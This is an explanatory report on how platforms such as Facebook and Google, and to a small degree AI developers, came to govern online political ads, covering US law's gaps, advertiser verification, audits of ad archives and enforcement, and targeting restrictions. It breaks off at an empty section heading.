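# Private rules for political ads and AI: the record of platforms and AI developers

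## How online companies came to write the rules for political ads

Since 2017, most of the working rules for online political ads have come from platforms such as Meta, Google, X and TikTok, which carry other people's posts and ads. Since about 2022, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also set rules for political uses of their models through usage policies, the contract terms that state what customers may not do with a model. These private rules usually came before any law, but auditors have found wide gaps between the rules platforms wrote and the rules they enforced, and a company can drop its own rules whenever it likes. Public regulation has failed too, often because of deadlock, but the evidence supports usage policies much better as a supplement to regulation than as a replacement for it.

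A political ad is a paid message about a candidate, party or election. Some companies and laws also count messages about a contested social issue, such as immigration or gun rights, and this choice greatly affects how many ads the rules cover.

### How a campaign buys an ad

Suppose that Elena Ruiz, an invented candidate for the US House of Representatives, wants to reach voters on Facebook. An aide can create a Page for the campaign, attach a credit card and pay to promote a post without speaking to anyone at the company. Facebook's policy chief wrote in *Hard Questions*, a series of posts answering critics, that the vast majority of the company's more than five million advertisers used self-service tools (Schrage, 2017).

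The aide then picks who is eligible to see the ad, such as people over 50 who live in the district and are interested in schools. The aide could instead upload the email addresses of past supporters, which Facebook matches to accounts, or choose people who have visited the campaign's website or liked its Page. Facebook calls these tools Custom Audiences, and it can extend such an audience to other people who resemble its members.

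The platform automatically chooses which eligible people see an ad, a step called ad delivery. Each time one of them opens Facebook, advertisers compete for the space in an auction. In a simplified version, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by its estimate of the chance that this person will click. Suppose Ruiz bids $2. His ad is worth 2 cents to the platform if shown to a retired teacher with a 1% chance of clicking, but 0.4 cents if shown to an electrician with a 0.2% chance. A shoe shop bids 50 cents, and its ad is worth 1 cent for either person because each has a 2% chance of clicking on it. The teacher therefore sees Ruiz's ad and the electrician sees the shoe shop's, even though the aide never excluded electricians.

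The campaign and the platform together choose who sees an online ad, and almost nobody else can observe how they choose. A rival or reporter who lives in the district can see a television spot, but an online ad shown to 4,000 selected people may go unnoticed by anyone who would object to it.

### The gap in US law

The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 requires many political ads to carry a disclaimer, a line such as "Paid for by Ruiz for Congress". The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the act. The commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and any ruling takes four votes.

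In 2002 Congress passed a second major campaign finance law, which regulated "public communications": broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and "any other form of general public political advertising". The FEC interpreted that phrase to exclude the whole internet. A federal court rejected this interpretation in *Shays v. FEC*, and the commission narrowed the exclusion slightly. Under its *Internet final rules* (2006), an online message counted if someone paid to place it on another person's website. Blogs, emails and a person's own site stayed exempt from the definition.

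Ruiz's campaign is a political committee, so its Facebook ads fell under the rule. An outside group that was not a political committee needed a disclaimer on its paid ads only for certain content, chiefly a call to elect or defeat a named federal candidate. If the group attacked "politicians who want open borders" and named nobody, its ad was probably outside the law altogether, because ads that address only policy issues likely escape campaign finance regulation, according to *Online Political Advertising*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. The 2002 law also covers ads that name a candidate within 60 days of a general election, even if they never urge a vote, but only if they are broadcast. An outside group's ad that attacked Ruiz by name in the last week of the race, without urging a vote, could thus need a sponsor's name on television but not on Facebook.

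The companies sought exemptions even for ads that the rule did cover. Google's text ads allowed 95 characters, and "Paid for by Ruiz for Congress" takes up 29 of them. The law already had an exception for "small items" such as bumper stickers and pens, and in 2002 the FEC had applied it to text messages of 160 characters. Google asked for the same exception, and Facebook (2010) wrote to the commission in support, repeating Google's argument that there was no principled reason to exempt the longer format but not the shorter one.

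In the FEC's *AO 2010-19* (2010), the commissioners could not find four votes on either of Google's questions, yet they concluded that Google's plan, which left the full disclaimer to the page that opened after a click, broke no law. Petersen wrote in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Matthew S. Petersen* that they "could not agree upon a rationale", so the opinion permitted Google's product without setting a principle that could be applied to later ones.

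Facebook made the next request in 2011. It asked for the small-items exception or, failing that, the exception for cases where a disclaimer is "impracticable", which the FEC had written with skywriting and water towers in mind. Under one draft answer, the commission would have refused both but accepted a link to a full disclaimer. On 15 June 2011 the commission again fell short of four votes and issued no opinion, as the FEC's *AOR 2011-09 (Facebook)* (2011) records. It failed in the same way over mobile ads in 2013, and did not tell an advertiser that certain Facebook ads needed disclaimers until around the end of 2017, according to a law firm's newsletter, *FEC Concludes Certain Facebook Ads Require Disclaimers* (2018).

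### The Russian ads of 2016

On 6 September 2017 Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, announced that about 470 fake accounts and Pages had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. Abramson (2017) reported that they probably originated in Russia. Facebook later attributed them to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. In early October Schrage estimated that 10 million people in the United States had seen at least one of the ads. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the second volume of a bipartisan investigation, later gave higher counts of 3,393 ads and 11.4 million people.

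Half of these ads cost less than $3 each, and about a quarter lost every auction and reached nobody. More than half of the views came after election day. The targeting was fairly crude. About a quarter of the ads were aimed at a particular state, city or university, only about 1% used Custom Audiences, and none used an uploaded contact list. Of the 1,519 ads that people saw before the vote, 77 mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The rest dealt with race, policing, immigration, guns and similar subjects, and many just invited people to follow a Page.

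This is weak evidence that the ads swayed the election. The Senate committee concluded that paid ads "were not key" to the operation, which cost around $1.25 million a month and relied far more on free posts. Facebook estimated that those posts reached as many as 126 million people. When Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee released the ads in May 2018, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Democrats release Facebook ads linked to Russian troll factory* (2018) described most of them as innocuous.

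The ads were much better evidence about the system that sold them. Almost all the payments were in roubles, and nobody at Facebook noticed at the time. Schrage's defence was that most people who pay in roubles are doing nothing wrong. That is fair, but it also means the company had no routine step for finding out who was behind a political message. US law forbade foreigners to spend money on American elections but gave platforms no particular duty to check. Because so few of the ads named a candidate, the 2006 disclaimer rule would have applied to hardly any of them, even with perfect enforcement. The ads broke Facebook's rules because their buyers used false identities, and Schrage conceded that the company's content rules would have allowed most of them if genuine people had bought them.

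### Why the companies moved before Congress

Facebook had reason to hurry. The Senate committee had asked it to testify in public, and BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Does More Explaining Ahead Of Its Date With Washington* described an "implied threat of regulation" if its account failed to satisfy members of Congress. Facebook could also act on its own. The committee admitted that it depended largely on the companies to identify Russian activity, and a company can change its terms of service without a legislative majority. In the autumn of 2017, Schrage promised identity checks for election advertisers and a public tool for looking up ads. Facebook began enforcing advertiser verification, with an ad archive attached, on 24 May 2018, 260 days after Stamos's announcement.

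Congress took up the issue at almost the same time, but as of December 2026 it has not passed the Honest Ads Act, which members of both chambers introduced in October 2017. The act would hold online political ads to the disclaimer requirements that already apply to television, radio and print. The House passed its provisions in March 2019 as part of a much larger elections bill, H.R. 1, which went no further. A second H.R. 1, with its own disclaimer provisions, passed the House 220 to 210 in March 2021 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Lindsey Graham and Mark Warner introduced what appears to be the most recent stand-alone version, the *Honest Ads Act* (2023), which went to the Senate rules committee and expired with that Congress. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff was preparing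 bills on paid influencers and AI-made likenesses of politicians, according to *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (Tani, 2026).

The FEC did somewhat better, adopting a rule on internet disclaimers in December 2022, eleven years after it first announced it was considering one. It lost its quorum on 30 April 2025, after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others left. That July it had three commissioners, one fewer than it needed for any major decision.

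### What kind of rule this is

Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy observed in *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* that platforms enacted their own policies in the absence of federal regulation specific to online political ads. Such an arrangement is usually called de facto governance. No legislature made the rules, but they bind in practice because a company controls access to something people need. If Facebook rejects an ad, the advertiser cannot run it there, even though no court or official took part in the decision. An AI developer's usage policy binds in the same way, since the developer can close a customer's account. Newspapers have always been free to refuse ads, but one online company's decision about what counts as political can apply to millions of advertisers, in countries whose voters have no say over it.

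Under self-regulation by an industry body, by contrast, competing firms accept a common standard, and someone other than the individual firm oversees it. BBB National Programs, an American non-profit, runs such schemes. Its *Before the Ad Runs* sets out guidance for political ads, which asks for an icon on the ad that links to a notice giving the advertiser's name, its contact details and a responsible person. Under co-regulation, a law sets the duty and the firms write the details. For example, a statute might require every large platform to keep an archive of political ads but let the platforms decide the format, with a regulator able to fine any that kept a poor archive.

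The line between voluntary and compulsory rules is unclear in practice. No law required the promises Facebook made in 2017, but a Senate hearing was approaching, and the company might well have promised less without it.

### Six tests for a rule

The same six questions apply to a platform's policy, an AI developer's policy and a statute.

| Test | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon does a rule follow the problem? | Count the days from the first public disclosure of the problem to the first enforcement |
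| Coverage | How much of the relevant activity does the rule reach? | Compare its scope with an independent list, such as all registered parties and candidates |
| Accuracy of enforcement | How often does the enforcer decide correctly? | Check a sample by hand, and count missed violations and false alarms separately |
| Durability | Does the rule last when it becomes costly or unpopular? | Compare dated versions of the text and note each weakening |
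| Accountability | Who can discover a mistake and have it put right? | Look for published reasons, appeals, outside access to data, and penalties |
| Effect on the harm | Did the problem shrink? | Compare the harm before and after, or between places with and without the rule |

Speed and durability are easy to measure, because dates and old versions of policies are mostly public. Accuracy is harder. Victor Le Pochat and Laura Edelson, who audited Facebook's enforcement around the world and described the results for the think tank CEPA, had to count both the political ads that Facebook missed and the ordinary ads that it labelled political. A company can always reduce one type of error by tolerating more of the other, so a single error rate can mislead. Coverage is also hard to measure, because the total number of political ads is unknown. Edelson and her co-authors could count the undeclared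 ads (political ads whose sponsors had not marked them as political) that Facebook eventually caught, but they could not tell how many it never caught, or whether the sponsors' names in the archive were true.

The most important test of a rule is whether it reduces the harm, but this is also the test with the least evidence. Facebook could estimate fairly closely how many people had at least one of the Russian ads on their screens, but that figure, 11.4 million, doesn't show whether the ads led anyone to vote differently or stay at home. Without a measure of the original harm, nobody can work out how much of it a later rule prevented.

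## Advertiser verification and public ad archives

Facebook and Google responded to the discovery of the Russian ads with similar systems. In 2018, both began requiring anyone who bought political ads in the United States to prove their identity and name the sponsor on each ad, and both opened a public archive of the ads. The companies checked some of this information but relied on advertisers to report the rest accurately, and auditors found most of the problems in the unchecked information.

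### What an advertiser had to do

Suppose an aide to Elena Ruiz, the invented candidate, wants to run a campaign ad on Facebook in the summer of 2018. The aide uploads a government-issued ID and enters a home address and the last four digits of a Social Security number. Facebook mails a unique code to that address, and the aide enters it on the website. This could take two weeks, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *An Overview of Facebook's Election-Related Disclosure Program for Advertisers* (2018), a law firm's note to its clients. If one person ran the campaign's Page and another bought its ads, both had to complete this process.

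From then on the aide supplied the facts and Facebook mostly accepted them. Facebook's notice to developers, *Marketing API, Ads with Political Content* (2018), required advertisers to identify their own political ads and name whoever funded them. Facebook printed that name at the top of the ad after the words "Paid for by". Clicking the line opened the ad's entry in the archive, which gave rough figures for its cost and audience, with the viewers' age, gender and location. *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018) announced for Facebook that people could search these ads for up to seven years.

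An advertiser could leave the political box unchecked. To catch such ads, Facebook reviewed every submission, mostly with software. If the software flagged an undeclared ad as political before it ran, Facebook rejected it, and the public never learned of the attempt. If the ad ran and was later flagged by the software or a user's complaint, Facebook took it down, archived it without a sponsor's name, and barred the advertiser from running political ads until it completed verification.

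Google asked buyers of US election ads for a government ID and confirmation that they were citizens or lawful permanent residents, according to its *Supporting election integrity through greater advertising transparency*. It also required the ads to name who paid for them. Google's ad archive opened on 15 August 2018, the day Smith (2018) announced it in *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads*. Facebook's rules covered ads about contested issues as well as elections, and only a definition that broad would have covered most of the Russian ads.

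| Step | What the company checked in 2018 | What it took on the advertiser's word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | That the buyer had one | Whether the buyer was acting for somebody else |
| Proof of location (Facebook) | That the buyer could receive a letter at a US address | Where the money came from |
| Declaration | Nothing at this step | Whether the ad was political |
| "Paid for by" line | On Facebook, little beyond a few forbidden names | Whether the named sponsor had really paid |
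| Detection of undeclared ads | The ad itself, mostly by software | Nothing |
| Entry in the archive | Spending and audience, from the company's own records | The sponsor's name |

The postal check made the methods used in 2016 more difficult. ProPublica's *What Facebook's New Political Ad System Misses* predicted that an overseas buyer would have more trouble promoting a rally under a false American name, or at least doing it without getting caught. A foreign group now needed a willing person with American identity papers and an American address, or had to run its ads undeclared.

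In October 2018, VICE News reporters tested the sponsor line on Facebook's political ads. Facebook made them verify their own identities and addresses but let them name other people as the sponsors, a group of senators complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (Warner and Klobuchar, 2018). In the first test, Facebook approved ads in the names of Vice President Mike Pence, the Democratic Party's chairman and the Islamic State group but refused Hillary Clinton's name without explanation, according to Privacy International's *Vice finds holes in Facebook's "Paid for" disclosure for political advertising*. The reporters then applied in the names of all 100 sitting senators, using ten empty Pages for made-up groups such as "Ninja Turtles PAC". Facebook approved all 100, usually within minutes, and refused only Zuckerberg's name in that round, according to VICE News' *We posed as 100 senators to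 run ads on Facebook* (2018).

VICE bought no ads, so its test doesn't show whether a later review would have stopped them. The digital rights network EDRi reported that Business Insider did run ads labelled "paid for by Cambridge Analytica", a political consultancy that had nothing to do with them. Facebook admitted that it should never have approved the senators' names. Leathern argued that the archive would let watchdogs hold advertisers to account. That is partly right, because a watchdog can still see the ad and the Page behind it, but a false name leads the watchdog to the wrong sponsor.

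### The first audit of the archive

Edelson and colleagues checked how well the archive worked in its first year. Each week they downloaded Facebook's list of US Pages that had run political ads, then used the company's data interface to fetch every ad from those Pages. This gave them about 3.7 million ads from 24 May 2018 to 1 June 2019, on which advertisers had spent at least $624 million. They compared this collection with Facebook's totals to see what was missing.

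Researchers found 357,099 ads in Facebook's archive with no sponsor's name, nearly 10% of the total. Advertisers had spent at least $37 million on them, and Facebook caught them only after people had seen them. More than half the Pages in the archive had never named a sponsor for any ad, though most of these Pages were small and together accounted for only 2.4% of the spending.

Advertisers could avoid verification by not declaring their ads as political. BoredPanda, an entertainment company in Lithuania, promoted its articles through 116 Pages, some belonging to paid influencers. Facebook repeatedly took down ads from these Pages as undeclared political ads, and none of the Pages ever disclosed who paid for its ads. BoredPanda probably couldn't have passed the US identity check because it was a Lithuanian company.

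Most of the names that advertisers did give were acceptable in form. In a sample of 330, three expert labellers found that 77% followed Facebook's format, another 20% added unnecessary details such as an address, about 2% used obscure acronyms and 1% named nobody. The labellers could judge only the form of a name, and a correctly formatted name could still hide the sponsor. Edelson and colleagues found 23 Pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio", "Union Patriots" and one aimed at Black women, that ran the same political ads at the same times. Each ad gave its own Page as the sponsor, as if 23 separate groups had paid. The ads cost $163,539 in total, at an average of $23 each, and people in Midwestern swing states saw them most. The researchers found 16 such networks, which had spent about $4 million. They could identify these networks only because the archive let them compare ads across Pages,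 which is good evidence that the archive is useful.

The archive was also unstable. The team could not retrieve 16,160 ads that Facebook included in its totals, and 7,817 ads that the team had already saved later disappeared from the archive. Software faults explained some of the gaps, and Facebook restored 46,210 ads after the researchers contacted it. It had removed others on purpose, including old ads from news publishers, which it had decided to exempt, and some ads whose sponsors disputed the political label. Many of these removals looked like fair corrections, since 79% of a sample of 300 did not seem to meet Facebook's criteria for the archive. But the sample also included ads from candidates for office, which clearly met the criteria.

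### How often Facebook recognised a political ad

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, counted some of the political ads that Facebook missed and that therefore never entered its archive. Facebook's website let anyone see every ad a Page was running, but those not marked as political disappeared when they stopped running. The researchers used software to visit the Pages about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021 and save their ads. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Pages that had each run at least one known political ad. Advertisers or Facebook had marked 4.2 million of these ads as political, leaving 29.6 million unmarked. The researchers checked each ad again 14 days after they first saw it to find out whether Facebook had taken it down as political.

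To check Facebook's decisions, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 ads from US advertisers that Facebook had flagged as political, and applied Facebook's own definition. They agreed that 166 of the ads (55%) were not political, including 73 for commercial products and 42 about COVID-19 or other health matters. Protocol's *How political advertisers get away with skirting Facebook's rules* (2021) reported that one flagged ad offered a recipe for "silky peanut butter pie".

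The researchers identified political ads that Facebook had missed by who ran them rather than by their content. Facebook's policy required politicians, parties and campaign groups to declare every ad they ran. The researchers listed about 100,000 obviously political Pages, using sources such as US and Brazilian election records and the categories that Pages chose for themselves, such as "Politician". They counted an ad from one of these Pages as missed if the advertiser had not declared it and Facebook had not flagged it within 14 days, and found 116,963 such ads.

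Facebook had flagged 72,678 undeclared ads worldwide. The researchers assumed that the American error rate held everywhere and split the total accordingly.

| | Facebook flagged the ad | Facebook did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Not counted |

From this table we can calculate precision, the share of flagged ads that were political, and recall, the share of undeclared political ads that Facebook flagged.

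- Precision = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45
- Recall = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

When Facebook flagged an ad, it was wrong more often than right, and it still missed nearly four in five of the political ads it was looking for. The 116,963 misses and 40,191 false alarms add up to 157,154 errors among 189,641 ads, which gives the most quoted result in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, that Facebook made the wrong decision 83% of the time.

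The 83% figure needs careful interpretation because it leaves out the millions of ordinary ads that Facebook correctly ignored. Including them would make the error rate tiny but uninformative, since even a very bad detector classifies most ordinary ads correctly.

The other figures depend on choices that favour Facebook. The three labellers could not agree on 69 of the 300 flagged ads, and the calculation counts all 69 as correct decisions by Facebook. The labellers often disagreed because they could not tell whether an ad about a social issue sought to influence opinion. One disputed ad was for a house with a candidate's sign visible in the yard. If only the 65 ads that all three considered political count as correct, precision falls to 0.22 and recall to about 0.12.

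The table also combines flagged ads from every kind of advertiser with missed ads from obviously political Pages alone. Those Pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, which should have been the easiest to catch, and Facebook flagged 6,010 of them, a recall of 4.9%.

In Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021), an NPR story, Edelson blamed Facebook's errors on "rudimentary" keyword matching and a lack of investment. Keyword matching can't be the whole explanation, since the labellers traced only six of the 166 false alarms to a mistaken word or name, such as a shop called Mayors. A simpler remedy for the misses would have been to check whether a Page described itself as a politician's.

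### Differences between countries

The audit also compared countries. In the United States, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads from Pages that put themselves in a political category. The worldwide figure for obviously political Pages was about 4.5%. It was 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia, which was 53 times the American rate. Le Pochat and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including software that works poorly in some languages and a failure to learn which subjects are politically sensitive locally.

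Each percentage is a share of all the political ads from those Pages, including the ads that advertisers declared, so a country can do well merely because its politicians declare their ads. That seems to be what happened in the United States. Of the 11,356 ads that obviously political American Pages failed to declare, Facebook flagged 416, or 3.7%. The paper's counts imply a rate of about 5% for the rest of the world. The comparison between countries is still good evidence that voters in Malaysia saw far more unlabelled political ads than American voters did, but it is weak evidence that Facebook's software worked better in English.

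### Why Meta could also claim success

Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not directly contest the findings when Protocol presented them. Its spokesperson said that "the vast majority" of the political ads were labelled correctly and that the study suggested "potential issues with less than 5 percent of all political ads".

The counts support this too. Advertisers had declared about 4.1 million ads themselves, and the audit's table lists another 189,641 disputed ads, or 4.4% of the combined total. Excluding false alarms, about 97% of the political ads in the study either ran with a proper label or eventually got one from Facebook. Facebook had to catch only 1.7% of the archived ads itself, compared with nearly 10% in Edelson's earlier audit. The two audits covered different countries, but the drop suggests that advertisers had learned the rules.

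Both readings are true because they measure different things. If Ruiz's aide declares an ad, it joins the 4.1 million and Facebook's detector plays no part. Meta's figure describes how people like the aide behave. If a group attacking Ruiz leaves the box empty and its ad gets past the first review, only the detector can identify the ad as political, and the audit's figures show how rarely it did so. The rule exists largely because of advertisers like that group, so the audit's reading matters more for judging enforcement. Meta's is more useful for judging how complete the archive is.

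Facebook was also fairly lenient with the advertisers it caught. It deleted only 458 of the 13,900 Pages where it had flagged an undeclared ad. All 75 Pages with the most flagged ads kept advertising, and only 22 of them began to declare more of their ads, 12 of them only temporarily. Some advertisers kept running undeclared ads even while Facebook had suspended political ads after the 2020 US election. Facebook typically took almost two days to flag an ad, while the typical political ad ran for less than three. The flagged ads were shown more than 2 billion times before they stopped running.

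The audit covered only ads that had passed Facebook's first review by software. The researchers could not see ads that Facebook rejected before they ran, and this omission, the audit's largest, probably makes Facebook look worse than it was. Facebook said that between March and election day in 2020 it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US because the advertiser had not completed verification. It gave no breakdown, and an advertiser could submit the same ad many times. But if even one in ten of these was a separate political ad, the first review stopped about 30 times as many as the 10,940 that the researchers found it had missed in the US.

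Other omissions make Facebook look better. The study covered only Pages with at least one known political ad, so it left out any Page that never declared an ad and never got caught, as a careful foreign operation would. The count of misses also excludes undeclared ads about social issues from charities, companies and pressure groups, which are harder to recognise than a politician's. The audit also leaves out countries where Facebook encouraged advertisers to declare political ads but didn't require it. Edelson told Protocol that the error rate was a "floor", which is right for the ads that got past the first review but may well be wrong for Facebook's review as a whole.

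### What auditors found in the European Union

An undeclared political ad that Facebook failed to detect used to disappear from public view when it stopped running. Le Pochat and Edelson therefore argued that the law should require platforms to publish all their ads. The EU's Digital Services Act imposed this requirement on the largest platforms, and in August 2023 Meta extended its archive to every ad aimed at people in the EU.

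Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) used the new archive in *No Embargo In Sight*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics. They labelled more than 3,000 ads by hand in 14 languages, following Meta's definition of a political ad, and trained a language model to sort ads by their text. They then ran the model on 30 million ads that appeared in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. They also labelled 100 ads per country that Meta had flagged and 100 that advertisers had declared political.

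A report on 16 countries estimated that advertisers had failed to declare about two thirds of political ads, and that Meta had flagged less than 5% of the undeclared ones. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) later put the share flagged in the same countries at 7.7%. Both studies found that about 60% of the ads Meta did flag fell outside its own guidelines, which is close to the American result from 2020. In the first report, Meta flagged 22.8% of undeclared ads in Ireland and 3.9% in Hungary. These figures exclude declared ads, unlike the country figures in the 2022 audit, so they are much better evidence that Meta's detector worked best in English.

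The estimate that two thirds of political ads went undeclared is less secure. Bouchaud said that about 2% of the 30 million ads, or 600,000, were political, according to CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks*. A model that wrongly labelled 1% of the ordinary ads as political would add nearly 300,000 false ones, which would make Meta's record look worse than it was. The researchers also found that fewer than half of the declared ads fitted Meta's guidelines, whereas the labellers in the 2022 audit rejected only 3% of declared US ads. European advertisers may declare ads out of caution, or the two teams may have read the guidelines differently. A simpler test that avoids most of these problems found that Meta had flagged 16.3% of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron.

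Bouchaud and colleagues also traced 3,826 ads from a pro-Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, which imitated the websites of real newspapers. The ads reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany, though this total counts some people more than once. Meta had flagged less than a fifth of the ads and had called the operation low-impact the previous August. According to AI Forensics, the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over political advertising after the report appeared.

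Leaked files later showed some of what Meta earned from this kind of advertising. The EU imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, in July 2023. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) linked the agency to more than 8,000 ads and estimated that Meta earned at least $338,000 from the agency's ads in the EU after the sanctions began. That is over three times what the Russian buyers spent on Facebook before and after the 2016 election. The case is strong evidence that verification did not keep out a determined foreign buyer. The ads drew only about 123,000 clicks, however, so this too is weak evidence of any effect on voters.

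Investigators also have less data on undeclared ads. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) could give views and spending for only 300 of the ads its reporters found, less than 3%, because Meta had flagged only those as political.

Most of this evidence concerns Meta, partly because it publishes more than its rivals. Bouchaud and colleagues judged its archive better than those of X, Snapchat and Bing, and outsiders can't run the same audit on a platform that withholds the data. But in 2021 Facebook cut off access for the New York University team behind both American audits over a browser plug-in that collected ads from volunteers. The 2022 audit could go ahead because it relied on the public archive.

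### The archives since 2025

The archives have begun to lose their oldest ads. Facebook promised in 2018 to keep ads for seven years, and it began removing the first ones on 24 May 2025, according to an update to Leathern's post. On that schedule, the ads from the 2018 midterm elections would have been gone by the end of 2025. Google went further in Europe and deleted seven years of political ad history, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, noted in November 2025. Historians studying those campaigns now depend on copies saved by outsiders.

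The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began as voluntary commitments, but since 1 July 2025 they have been open to audit under the Digital Services Act, according to EDMO (2025), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU that autumn, so advertisers there can no longer declare an ad as political on their platforms. Any political ad that still runs is undeclared, and the platform has to identify it without the advertiser's help.

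Monitors of Hungary's 2026 election found that the platforms acted on individual ads after complaints but failed to spot patterns across accounts and campaigns, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026). The Hungarian research institute Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that were almost identical to material Meta had already taken down. Google sent no written reply and removed none of them.

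## Limits on targeting people by personal attributes

Verification and ad archives help outsiders learn who paid for a political ad, but they don't stop the sponsor from showing it only to people of one religion or one party. Preventing this requires an attribute restriction, a rule against choosing an audience by a personal trait such as race, religion, politics, age or postal code. Google adopted one for election ads in 2019. Facebook refused to do so in January 2020, then removed some of its targeting options for all advertisers two years later. Housing ads offer better evidence than political ads about whether such rules work, because American law forbids discrimination in housing and government lawyers eventually made Facebook measure who saw the ads.

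### Three ways to reach a group

Before 2022, a campaign that wanted to reach Catholic voters on Facebook could pick "Catholic Church" from a menu of interests.

If the campaign already knows some Catholic supporters, the aide can upload a list of them as a Custom Audience. Software scrambles, or "hashes", the email addresses and phone numbers before Facebook matches them to accounts.

The aide can also ask Facebook to find people similar to those on the list, a group it calls a Lookalike Audience. Facebook looks for patterns in the behaviour of, say, 2,000 supporters and picks other users who show the same patterns. The aide never learns which patterns mattered. If most of the 2,000 are Catholic, many of the new people probably will be too, even though nobody chose them by religion.

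A rule against one of these methods leaves the others open. Access to the methods also varies, since anyone with a credit card can use a menu but only an established campaign has a long list to upload.

### What Google and Facebook decided

Until late 2019, verified advertisers in the United States could aim election ads on Google at people it classed as left-leaning, right-leaning or independent, or use public voter records to pick an audience. The New York Times' *Google Policy Change Upends Online Plans for 2020 Campaigns* (2019) reported the end of both options. In *An update on our political ads policy*, Google said it would limit election advertisers to targeting by age, gender and location, down to the postal code. They could still place ads by context, such as beside a video or article about the economy. Google applied the rule first in Britain, ahead of its general election, and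 in the rest of the world from 6 January 2020. From the same date, Google (2019) barred the use of political affiliation in personalised ads worldwide, ending an exception for the United States.

Google said it limited targeting so that more people would see each election ad and be able to discuss it, as they can with television, radio and print ads. It admitted that direct mail is targeted more narrowly. It also said it would make the change regardless of the cost, but the cost was small. American campaigns had spent about $128 million on Google ads since May 2018, while Google's advertising revenue in 2018 alone was $116 billion. The rule is therefore weak evidence of whether Google would keep an expensive one.

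Campaigns objected most loudly when Facebook seemed likely to follow. In November 2019 a Facebook executive said that limits on targeting were unlikely but that nothing was "off the table". Fortune (2019) reported that Gary Coby, digital director of President Trump's re-election campaign, replied that limits would "silence voters" and move small donations into "Facebook's pocket". His point about donations is arithmetically sound. If showing an ad costs 1 cent and one person in 20 gives money, the campaign pays 20 cents to find a donor. If a limit forces it to use a broader audience where only one person in 100 gives, it pays $1. Some Democrats agreed with Coby about the policy. Tara McGowan, who ran the Democratic digital group ACRONYM, was "thrilled" when Facebook decided against limits, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Facebook Won't Curb Ad Targeting, Pledges More 'User Control'*.

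Limits may also favour incumbents and other campaigns with large contact lists. An incumbent can email past donors, while a challenger has to find supporters among strangers. The effect depends on the rule. Google ended targeting by uploaded lists as well as by political categories, so a large list no longer helped on Google, though a campaign could still use it on Facebook or by email. A rule that removes targeting categories but still allows uploaded lists clearly favours campaigns that have large lists. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about how campaigns work than on measured results.

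Facebook defended the targeting of political ads in January 2020. Leathern (2020), in *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads*, wrote that charities, activists and both parties' committees had told the company how much they needed targeting to reach "key audiences". Leathern also suggested that narrow targeting was uncommon, reporting that more than 85% of US presidential candidates' spending on Facebook went to campaigns with estimated audiences above 250,000.

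This figure is less reassuring than it sounds. It measures spending, so thousands of cheap ads with tiny audiences could fit within the other 15%. It leaves out candidates for lower office, for whom 250,000 people may be a third of the district. A large audience can also consist entirely of people with one trait. Sam Jeffers, who monitors online political ads, gave another reason for doubt in *Facebook Continues to Balk on Political Ad Limits*, an Associated Press story published by Truthdig. He said roughly 100,000 voters in three or four states had effectively decided the 2016 election.

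Facebook promised people more control over political ads instead of limiting how advertisers could target them. People would be able to see fewer political ads and opt out of ads aimed at them through an uploaded list. They could also make themselves eligible for ads that a candidate had used a list to exclude them from, such as fundraising ads. Leathern added that private companies should not be making these decisions and endorsed the Honest Ads Act, but that bill concerned disclosure and would not have changed Facebook's targeting tools.

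Facebook decided not to limit political ad targeting despite pressure for a change from critics including federal regulators, privacy advocates and some of its own employees, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook won't limit political ad targeting or stop false claims under new ad rules*.

Less than two years later the company, by then called Meta, partly changed course. In *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, Chen (2021) announced that Meta would remove targeting options for interests that people might find sensitive. These covered health, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, and political beliefs and figures, and included "Chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays" and "same-sex marriage". Most existing campaigns could keep using them until 17 March 2022. The change applied to all advertisers, not only political ones. Reuters (2021) contrasted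 it with Meta's earlier statement that it would not limit how political advertisers reached voters.

Meta attributed the change to the concerns of civil rights experts and policymakers. ZDNet's *Facebook to remove some ad targeting functions by January* also quoted Meta's defence that the options had never recorded anyone's personal attributes, only "people's interactions with content on our platform". That is accurate, but an interest in Jewish holidays is useful to an advertiser mainly as a clue that somebody is Jewish. The privacy group EPIC said in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for 'Sensitive' Characteristics, But Targeted Ads to Remain* (2021) that the change fell "well short" of what was needed. Meta kept Custom Audiences, so the change favoured campaigns with large lists.

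### Why a trait can disappear from the menu and still matter

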